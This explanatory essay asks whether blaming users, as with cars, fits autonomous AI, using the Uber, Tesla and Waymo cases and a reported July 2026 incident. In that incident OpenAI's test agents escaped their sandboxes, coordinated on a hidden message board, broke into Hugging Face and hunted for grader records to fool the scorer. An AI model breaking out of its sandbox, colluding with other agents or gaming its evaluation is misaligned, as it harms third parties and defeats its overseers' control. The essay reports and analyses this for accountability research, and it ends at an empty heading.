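# Blaming the User: Where the Comparison with Cars, Guns and Other Products Breaks Down for Autonomous AI

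## What blaming the user assumes

The user-misconduct framing is the claim that a product's harms come from people who misuse it, so the remedy is to correct or punish those people. Makers of many products have used it. In *There are No 'Accidents'* (2022), the journalist Jessie Singer describes building firms that blame a worker's fatal fall on his failure to wear a harness, and drug companies that blame an overdose on the drug user. Critics of the AI industry expect AI companies to do the same, and many of them base that expectation on the older cases.

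Experience with cars and guns may be a poor guide to AI. A car or a gun does nothing until someone uses it. Some AI systems now work towards a goal for hours without anyone watching the individual steps, and others will help with nearly any task a person can describe. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on what people mean by the comparison, and they tend to mean several things at once.

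### The nut behind the wheel

The standard example comes from the American car industry. "The nut behind the wheel" is the driver, a pun on the nut that holds a steering wheel in place. *A radical look at auto safety* (Taylor, 2015) traces the saying back about 90 years, to the 1920s. In *There Are No Accidents with Jessie Singer*, an episode of the podcast The War on Cars, Singer said that for the first half of the twentieth century Americans had no real notion that the car itself affected who lived and who died. Carmakers benefited because nobody was talking about cars.

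Crash research shifted attention from what causes crashes to what injures people in them. Hugh De Haven was the only survivor of a plane crash in 1917, and he credited his lap belt. He later spent years dropping eggs and found that an egg could fall a hundred feet onto three inches of rubber without breaking, so injury depended on what the body hit as well as on the fall. He then studied photographs of car crashes and listed the most dangerous parts of a car, including steering columns that did not collapse and sharp dashboard knobs. By Singer's account, the carmakers thanked him and then did nothing for a decade.

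In October 1961 John F. Gordon, the president of General Motors, told the National Safety Congress that foolproof and crashproof cars were a "wholly unrealistic" idea. *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* (Weingroff, 2003) quotes his speech and the reply from the lawyer Ralph Nader. In February 1966, a few months after his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out, Nader told a Senate subcommittee that a civilised society "should want to protect even the nut behind the wheel". He granted that drivers look out of the window or drive drunk, but he wanted them protected when they did. He thought making cars crashworthy would be a faster and cheaper way to do that than making every driver perfect.

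### Three claims in one comparison

People who bring this story into an argument about AI usually want it to support the claims that AI companies will blame their users, that the product's design is the real cause of the harm, and that the design should be changed because this works better than correcting users. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

The prediction already has the most support. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) interpret ChatGPT's small notice to check important information, and companion apps' reminders that the AI is not a real person, as ways of moving the burden onto users. That interpretation is fair, but it concerns only what companies say. A company can blame its user purely out of self-interest and still be right about who caused the harm.

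Even for cars, it is harder to tell whether the design is to blame. *We Need Another Ralph Nader To Save Us From Ourselves* (2015), an article at The Truth About Cars, cites federal data for 2005 to 2007 that attributed 94 percent of crashes to drivers and about 2 percent to vehicles. Taylor reports that the journalist Malcolm Gladwell similarly concluded that the variables that really matter have to do with the driver. Figures like these deserve some suspicion. Weingroff recounts that John Connor, the US Secretary of Commerce in Nader's day, traced the belief in driver error partly to accident reports, which tended to describe crashes as traffic violations. An analysis by the Bureau of Public Roads had also found that almost entirely different drivers crashed each year, so taking repeat offenders off the road would hardly change the next year's total. A form for recording which driver broke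 a rule will lead to a driver being blamed, and it will not show whether a better steering column would have saved him.

The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sees promise in applying to AI a body of law that focuses on defects in the product itself. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, describe how people already suing AI companies argue that the company knew users would rely on the system's answers and could have designed it to slow down or qualify its advice, so the harm came from a design choice and not from misuse.

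Safer car design can be the right remedy even when the car did not cause the crash, and Nader's testimony is the best evidence for that. Two of his working principles apply whatever the cause. One was that safety measures are more reliable when they do not depend on people's repeated cooperation. The other was that engineers can break the chain of events that leads to an injury before anyone fully understands it.

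The reverse combination, in which a product causes harm and nobody knows how to fix it, matters more for AI. Nader could point to brakes, tyres and fuel tanks that engineers already knew how to improve, and Singer says that carmakers held a patent on the collapsible steering column while they left it out of their cars. By contrast, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question* (Lazzaro, 2025) that researchers do not deeply understand why generative AI systems work, and that the techniques for keeping them safe are "still much too limited and brittle". If he is right, fixing the design partly depends on unfinished research, and in the meantime the practical choices include limiting what the system can access or not releasing it.

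### What has to be true for the user to be at fault

Blaming the user makes sense on four conditions. There has to be a user distinct from the maker, and that user has to have done the harmful act and been able to do otherwise. The product's function also has to be fixed before anyone uses it, because otherwise nobody can say what counts as misuse. A crash caused by a drunk driver in a car that works properly meets all four conditions.

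The developer is the company that trains the AI model. The deployer is the person or business that sets an AI system to work and gives it access and tasks. A bank that puts a developer's model on its help desk is a deployer, and the bank's customers are users of that system. Someone who gives an AI system access to their own email and calendar is both deployer and user. A developer can also be its own deployer, and then there is no separate user to blame, as when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

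An AI agent is an AI system that is given a goal and tools and chooses its own steps. Herbosch (2025) stresses in *Liability for AI Agents* that such systems interact with their environment independently, often with little or no human oversight. This makes it harder to defend the assumption that the user did the harmful act. When a user types "find me a cheaper supplier", the agent chooses which emails, purchases or logins to use in pursuing that aim.

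Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims or methods that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Lazzaro describes a clear case of someone turning to an AI system for a harmful purpose. Police said that Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, had used ChatGPT to research explosives and possible targets. An agent that deletes a customer's records to finish a tidying job faster would be a case of misalignment. Plenty of harm fits neither category. Maitra and colleagues mention lawyers who cited AI-generated falsehoods in court. The lawyers did not mean to deceive anyone, but they were careless, and they could have avoided the mistake because checking citations is an ordinary part of their work. People who leave an agent running overnight are often in a weaker position, because they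 have no ready way to stop it as a driver can stop a car.

Older product law assumed that a product has a fixed function, a condition readers often overlook. An essay from the Cato Institute gives the classic example of a man whose Coke bottle explodes as he opens it. He can recover from the maker, but not if he misused the bottle or somebody else had shaken it to the point of danger. Everyone knows what a bottle is for, so everyone can tell ordinary use from misuse. A writer at The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, argued in 2023 that generative AI came with no manual, stated purpose or description of appropriate use, partly because the companies did not know how to write one. Developers do publish lists of forbidden uses, which help with the obvious cases, but customers still can't learn from them what the system will do when they use it in a permitted way.

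### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Blame is one way to decide who should pay for a harm. Lawyers and economists have another that mostly sets blame aside. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) sets out a rule that places liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at least cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and society spends as little as possible on accidents and on avoiding them.

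They set their rule against the usual test for negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The test comes from the American judge Learned Hand and fits in one line. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent sometimes deletes its customers' files, and that the losses come to $10 million a year across a million customers, or $10 each. A customer could prevent the loss by watching the agent work, at a cost in time of $50 a year. Since $50 is more than $10, the customer who does not watch is not negligent. The developer could prevent the same losses for everyone with a confirmation step that costs $2 million. Since $2 million is less than $10 million, the developer who leaves it out is negligent.

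A court that applies Hand's test has to make this calculation itself, and for a new technology it will rarely have the figures. Under the rule that Calabresi and Hirschoff prefer, the court only has to decide which party was better placed to make the calculation and act on it, and that party bears the loss. This is a form of strict liability, which means liability for harm whether or not anyone took reasonable care. Sharkey applies the idea to AI in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, observes that the opacity of AI systems matters less under this approach, because the aim is to reduce the cost of accidents, not to explain each decision.

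The rule does not inherently favour users. If customers in the invented example could protect themselves by switching on a backup for fifty cents each, they would become the cheapest avoiders. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of steam trains whose sparks set fire to crops. If the cheapest precaution is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less readily, there is a case for leaving most of the loss with the farmer. In theory, the parties could bargain to reach the cheapest precaution wherever the law put the loss, a result economists call Coase's theorem. But a developer cannot bargain one by one with millions of customers, let alone with strangers whom an agent might harm, so in practice it matters where the law puts the loss.

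Even for ordinary cars, people still disagree about how far to push the rule against manufacturers. A 2019 article from the Cato Institute proposes making carmakers pay for crashes in general, on the grounds that they are best able to reduce and insure the costs. But Gladwell estimated that having too few traffic police caused more deaths in an average year in Oregon than three notorious car defects combined. If he is right, some of the cheapest precautions are not ones that carmakers can take.

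### Four questions for each case

The conditions for blame and the rule about cost together give four questions to put to any harm that involves an AI system:

1. Was there a user apart from the developer?
2. Did that user intend or foresee the harm?
3. Who or what chose the harmful act?
4. Who could most cheaply have prevented it?

Foresight is likely to cause the most argument, because what people can be expected to foresee changes over time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that deployers now know, or ought to know, that agents can cause such harm, because of published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. On that view, a business that loses its records to an agent after many such incidents is careless, though the first to do so was only unlucky. The same reasoning applies to developers, who also read about the incidents and usually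 know more about them. It also covers foreseeable misuse, meaning wrong use that a maker should expect and design against.

Saying that the agent chose the act may accurately describe what happened inside a computer, but it can also be convenient for a company. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the more people attribute independent agency to software, the more companies will seek to limit their liability for what it does. Air Canada made a similar attempt when it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Showing that the agent chose the act can therefore establish that the user did not choose it, but it doesn't determine who should pay.

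### Three objections to the comparison

The most basic objection is that there may be no culpable user, meaning one who intended the harm, foresaw it or carelessly risked it. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a harm occurs and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. If agents regularly cause harm that their users could not have expected, blaming the user no longer works as a defence, and the comparison with cars becomes a poor guide because it assumes a driver who can be blamed. The gap may be narrower than it looks, because the people who run developers and deployers also make decisions, and they can still be to blame when the user is innocent.

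Others doubt that there is a clear line between product and user. A car is finished when it leaves the factory, but what a general-purpose AI system does depends on its training, the deployer's instructions and what the user types, so the user partly creates whatever caused the harm. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the view that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control. But this leaves open how a court should divide the liability, and a user can end up paying half the damages for a fault that only the developer could have found.

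The objection about malicious people weakens the critics' own case. Some dangers may come mainly from people who want to do harm, and for those the user-misconduct framing is at least half right. Maitra and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean to excuse individual misuse. A reader of *Principles For Product Liability* points out that a design change that protects against users' mistakes is often worth the money, because the maker pays once and users no longer have to be constantly careful. Designing against malice is often not worth it, because a malicious person can avoid the harm at no expense by not causing it, and will otherwise look for a way around the design.

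Singer's own story includes a case where the same safeguard prevents both accidents and deliberate harm. In 2006 a drunk driver turned onto the Hudson River Greenway, a cycle path in Manhattan, and killed a friend of hers. Other people died there before and after that crash, and the path stayed open to cars. About a decade later a man deliberately drove a rented truck down the same route and killed eight people. Only after that attack did the authorities put protection at every entrance, and drivers can no longer get onto the path by mistake or on purpose. An AI developer has a harder job than a city with a cycle path, because someone whose request a chatbot refuses can reword it and try again a minute later, or take it to another company's model.

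## Who is at fault as cars take over the driving

Engineers grade cars on a scale from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 2 the car steers and keeps its distance, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 4 the car drives itself within set limits, such as a mapped route. In the cases so far, blame has not followed this scale, with the driver taking nearly all of it at Level 2 and the maker taking all of it once the driver's seat is empty.

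### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which left enough time to stop. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and each time it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. Uber had also not programmed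 it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not identify an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had built in a one-second pause before any emergency braking, so that a false alarm could clear and the safety driver could take over. By the end of that second, it was too late to avoid Herzberg, and Uber had designed the system not to brake at full force if that would only soften a crash. The Volvo came from the factory with its own emergency braking, but Uber turned it off in autonomous mode because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the factory system on, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than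 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

That left Vasquez, whose account with a video service had streamed a television show for the whole trip, according to the service's records. The car's inward-facing camera showed her looking down for about a third of the trip, once for more than 26 seconds. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

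The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a machine that nearly always works. Vasquez had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research the NTSB reviewed found that people get worse at catching an automated system's failures as the system becomes more reliable.

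Uber had reason to know this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its ban on phones. Yet its supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

When Uber returned to public roads nine months after the crash, it had restored the second crew member and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It had also moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In Uber's own simulation, its newer software started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash. None of these changes needed a scientific breakthrough. Vasquez could have prevented the crash simply by looking up, but people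 are bad at watching a road for hours when nothing happens. If the loss should fall on whoever could most easily have prevented it, Uber is a better candidate than Vasquez.

### Why prosecutors charged the driver and not the company

The county prosecutor's office in Phoenix had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk. In a March 2019 letter, Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and she sent the rest of the case back to Phoenix. She gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, so any account of why Uber was not charged is partly guesswork.

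The NTSB's findings suggest why prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. Arizona law and Uber's phone policy both forbade drivers to watch video, so the evidence pointed to a clear breach by one person. Uber itself had few specific rules to follow. No federal standard required the emergency braking it had disabled, and when it started testing, Arizona required little more than someone who could direct the car if necessary. A company can be negligent without breaking a specific rule, but proving a crime is much harder when the fault consists of design and staffing decisions spread across a division of more than a thousand people.

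Prosecutors in Phoenix charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers disputed the prosecution's account, saying she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another, on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between the two accounts. Her lawyer told the judge that with a single person in the car, "It was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019).

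### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez may have been what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the press covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes in its summary of her work that this reverses the car's arrangement, because the human takes the damage and the technology is protected. This can happen by accident or by design.

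Vasquez fits the description in some respects. She was the only person prosecutors charged, and she had little influence over the software, the disabled brakes or the size of the crew. An article in the Arizona State Law Journal raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect her, or anyone, to respond instantly when the car neither stops nor alerts its backup driver. The description fits her less well if she was watching television. Elish's idea is most persuasive for an operator who tried and could not have succeeded, but the NTSB thought that an attentive person in that seat probably would have succeeded. The technology was harmed too, since Uber lost its Arizona programme.

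Still, Uber had designed a system whose last safeguard was a person's unbroken attention, in a job that wears attention down. Ralph Nader's principle that safety should not depend on people's repeated cooperation applies more strongly here than to ordinary driving, where steering gives the driver something to do. It also applies to AI agents, because someone who must approve an agent's actions one after another, nearly all of them harmless, is in much the same position as Vasquez.

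### A jury divides the blame: Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike Vasquez, who was paid to watch the car, George McGee was driving a car he had bought. On 25 April 2019 he was in Key Largo, Florida, in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. McGee had dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV.

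In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, which left McGee with the larger share. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to the electric-car news site Electrek (2026).

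Tesla's defense was a nearly pure case of blaming the user. After the verdict, it said McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. The jury evidently believed that he was mostly to blame but that Tesla was also at fault. One dispute concerned what Tesla had led drivers to expect. Tesla objected that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, but Judge Beth Bloom rejected the objection. The danger was also already known. In 2017, two years before the Key Largo crash, the NTSB urged six makers of Level 2 cars to develop better ways of sensing whether the driver was paying attention. It did so after an earlier fatal crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck. Looking away from a car that seems to be driving itself is a very clear example of foreseeable misuse.

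In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the trial evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several groups support the company. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. With Tesla's compensation set at $42.6 million, that would be about $128 million.

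The foundation's argument confuses how much of a crash a company caused with how badly the company behaved. A company that caused less than half of a crash can still have behaved very badly. The size of the award is easier to attack. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible, and an appeals court could well find punitive damages of nearly five times the compensation excessive, even if it accepts that Tesla did wrong.

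The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urges the court to reject any duty on carmakers to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Carmakers do need to know what the law expects of them, and they can't if juries invent requirements after a crash. But if carmakers only had to match their competitors, they could have avoided liability for leaving out the collapsible steering column for as long as they all left it out. AI developers will be able to make the same argument, and their industry has had much less time to agree on what is standard.

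### A traffic stop with nobody to ticket

On the last weekend of September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers when a driverless Waymo taxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The officers pulled it over but let it go without a ticket because, they wrote online, their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (quoted in Newsday, 2025).

California had already passed a law that would close the gap, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the detailed rules in April 2026. Under the procedure in the department's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), since 1 July 2026 a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law may issue a notice to the manufacturer of the driving technology. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer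 has marked the incident as dangerous. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit to operate. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the DMV investigates the incident, decides what the company has to fix, and can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company cannot fix it.

Local news called these notices traffic tickets, but they work differently. A ticket punishes one driver for one act. The DMV's instructions to manufacturers list no fine for the violation itself, so an illegal U-turn may cost Waymo less than it would cost a commuter. Fining one commuter does nothing about the next, and removing bad drivers did little good in Nader's day. But a fix to Waymo's software can change how every car in the fleet behaves, so correcting the driver is now an effective remedy.

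The rules also cover the remote operators of driverless taxis, who could become a new moral crumple zone. The DMV expects police at the scene to speak to the operator, but the officer tells the operator that the notice will go to the manufacturer instead.

### When nobody seems to have had control

The officers in San Bruno faced a practical version of a problem that the computer scientist Andreas Matthias had described two decades earlier in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, but this is fair only if they could foresee and influence its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning from experience can behave in ways that its maker and operator are in principle unable to predict. Matthias concluded that they cannot then be responsible for that behaviour, and that society would have to either give up such machines,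 which he thought unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that the less people can directly control or intervene in a machine's behaviour, the less anyone can reasonably hold them responsible for it. On this view, the user becomes less to blame, but the blame does not automatically shift elsewhere.

Critics mostly attack the step from "could not predict this act" to "cannot be responsible". People are often to blame for harms whose details they could not predict, as when someone lets an untrained dog loose in a playground and it bites a child. The decision to release a system known to be unpredictable can be careless in the same way. Uber could not have known that its software would misclassify Elaine Herzberg that night. But it knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, because it trained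 its safety drivers to expect them, and it still put software on the road that did not account for them.

Another reply is that a machine has no right to act on its own account, so it has only the freedom a person lends it to pursue that person's aims. On this view, whoever sets the machine going accepts responsibility before it acts. This leaves no gap in responsibility, but perhaps too easily. It could put all the responsibility on the customer who pressed the button, who usually knows the least about what the machine might do.

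Other philosophers accept that something is missing but say that Matthias described only part of it. They distinguish three problems. There may be no one who deserves blame, there may be no one who can explain to the people harmed or to the public what happened, and the people who build and use a system may fail to recognise their duties. This distinction is helpful for San Bruno, where everybody knew whose car it was but no procedure obliged Waymo to answer to the state. California could write one.

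Legislators can also fill the gap with strict liability, which at least compensates the victims. People who think the gap is real reply that paying compensation is different from being to blame, and that victims often want a person to answer for what happened. They have a point. The wish for a culprit may help to explain the moral crumple zone, because the person who was looking at her phone is much easier to blame than a company whose employees share the fault.

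The three car cases give Matthias little support so far. In each, identifiable people made decisions they could have made differently. Uber's software was also very different from the machine he had in mind, since its worst failures came from rules that engineers chose, like the one-second pause. A better test would be a harm that competent engineers looked for and still could not have anticipated, and modern AI models may well cause such harms.

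### Does blame follow control?

The Uber and Tesla cases cast doubt on the guess that blame moves to the maker as control does. Uber's system did all of the driving in Tempe, and Tesla's did only part of it in Key Largo. Yet Tesla faces a $243 million judgment, while Uber was not charged and Vasquez, the person in its driver's seat, was convicted. The comparison is imperfect because Vasquez's case was criminal and Tesla's was civil. Uber also settled, so no jury divided the fault in Tempe, and a civil jury might have given Uber a much larger share than Tesla's 33 percent.

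Who is blamed seems to depend more on the kind of law involved than on the level of automation. Prosecutors have tended to charge the person closest to the crash. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors later charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter, in what was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system. Civil claims reach companies more readily, because a jury can divide responsibility by percentage and a company can pay damages. There are too few cases to call this more than a tendency, but it fits the purposes of criminal and civil law. It also means that a company can pay most of the damages while the only person convicted is an hourly worker.

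Benavides also shows that "control" can mean two things. If Tesla is right about the accelerator, McGee had more control of the car in the last seconds than anyone else. Tesla controlled where Autopilot would switch on, how closely it monitored the driver and what its chief executive told customers about it. The jury found fault with both and assigned the driver the larger share. Uber's managers also had the second kind of control, but they faced no criminal liability for it.

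The guess should work best for Waymo, because the company has all the control and there is no driver to share the blame. Yet for years Waymo had the weakest result of the three. Until July 2026, a police officer who saw a driverless car break a traffic law could not write a ticket. Blame passed to the company only when a legislature changed the law and a regulator worked out the paperwork, after the driverless taxis were already on the road.

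## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was their developer, deployer and user. It had trained the models, chosen the test and set the agents running on its own systems. Even a driverless taxi has a passenger who chose where to go, but nobody outside OpenAI had sent the agents to Hugging Face.

The two fullest accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published one, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, alongside a shorter post. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and a copy of the messages those agents had sent one another. Two of its writers were on the staff of METR, which measures what AI models can do, and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research,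 which works on AI safety.

### A test with impossible tasks

ExploitGym tests hacking skill. An agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing dangerous hacking work. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet. The agents could install software only through a package service that OpenAI hosted.

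The ExploitGym paper estimates that the intended weakness was useless for retrieving the flag in about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Each agent was told to use only the intended weakness and that it would fail if it took another route, so it had no permitted way to pass when that weakness was useless. The main model in the test was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent.

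On 7 July OpenAI began launching a round of these tests with at least tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes for other agents in the package service, and it asked them for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

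### What they reached

The agents got onto the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' working logins, which were publicly available online, and shared them with the rest. The next day, agents used these logins and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to start running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

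By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They took credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging platform. They also copied some private data and put part of it in public datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that most of its customers use. The agents also used other people's accounts on a few outside services and took control of an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

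The attack seems to have collapsed partly by luck. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them, since there is no sign that they all ran out of budget at the same time. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI played no deliberate part in ending the attack, because it did not yet know its agents were there.

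### Why they went to Hugging Face

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues report a different main motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they hardly needed the solutions. They were more worried about how OpenAI would score the test. Some had read the published ExploitGym paper, and they assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which they hoped would show how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

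OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

Investigators can say something about the agents' motives because the models write out a chain of thought, a running text in which they work through a task. It contains no sign of a grudge against Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the chain of thought does show that agents recognized they were somewhere they should not be. One wrote that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on as if it now had permission. A few agents wrote that the attack was unethical and stayed out of it. More than 90 percent of the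 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in.

The account of the agents' motives deserves some caution. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also run about 5 percent of the attacking agents. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may make their account too charitable. The number of messages is more certain because the messages survive.

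### Two companies, one break-in

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, though it did not know whose model the agents were using. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

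On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to find out whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a security tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity in the company's research systems. Agents from the same family of tests had by then gained administrator access to a cluster there. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they asked Hugging Face about them, the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this the next day. Fortune noted that OpenAI did not publicly describe the message board until a talk on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference.

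OpenAI took 11 days to notice that something was wrong after its agents regained access to the internet on 8 July. It disclosed the incident quickly once it had made the connection.

### Looking for somebody else to blame

There was no user apart from the developer. The closest to careless outsiders were the people whose logins had ended up online and the Modal customer whose application required no password. They did receive a little of the blame. Akshat Bubna, Modal's technology chief, told Reuters that a customer had left open a system that anyone on the internet could use, that "the rogue agent" had used it, and that Modal's own platform had held up. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the statement on his blog. It seems accurate, and OpenAI's report supports it, but it is also a small example of the user-misconduct framing and does not explain what OpenAI's agents were doing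 there.

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the harm. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, which fits all the evidence so far. That does not settle whether OpenAI broke hacking laws. Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm is harder to judge than its intent, because it depends on what the company had already seen its agents do.

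The agents chose the harmful acts themselves, against their instructions, and OpenAI calls the attack an example of "dangerous actions that no human directed". But when OpenAI went back through its training records, it found that it had sometimes rewarded models for smaller versions of this behaviour without noticing. In one training task, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

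OpenAI could also have prevented the harm most easily. Hugging Face has good reason to fix the flaws the agents used, since other attackers could have used them too. But to stop this attack, Hugging Face would have had to prepare for every possible intruder, while OpenAI only had to watch one test that it was running. People who put passwords online could have prevented some of the harm with almost no effort, but some people will always post them, as OpenAI must have known.

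No outsider was culpable, but OpenAI's own reports are the best evidence that someone was still responsible.

### What OpenAI switched off and what it missed

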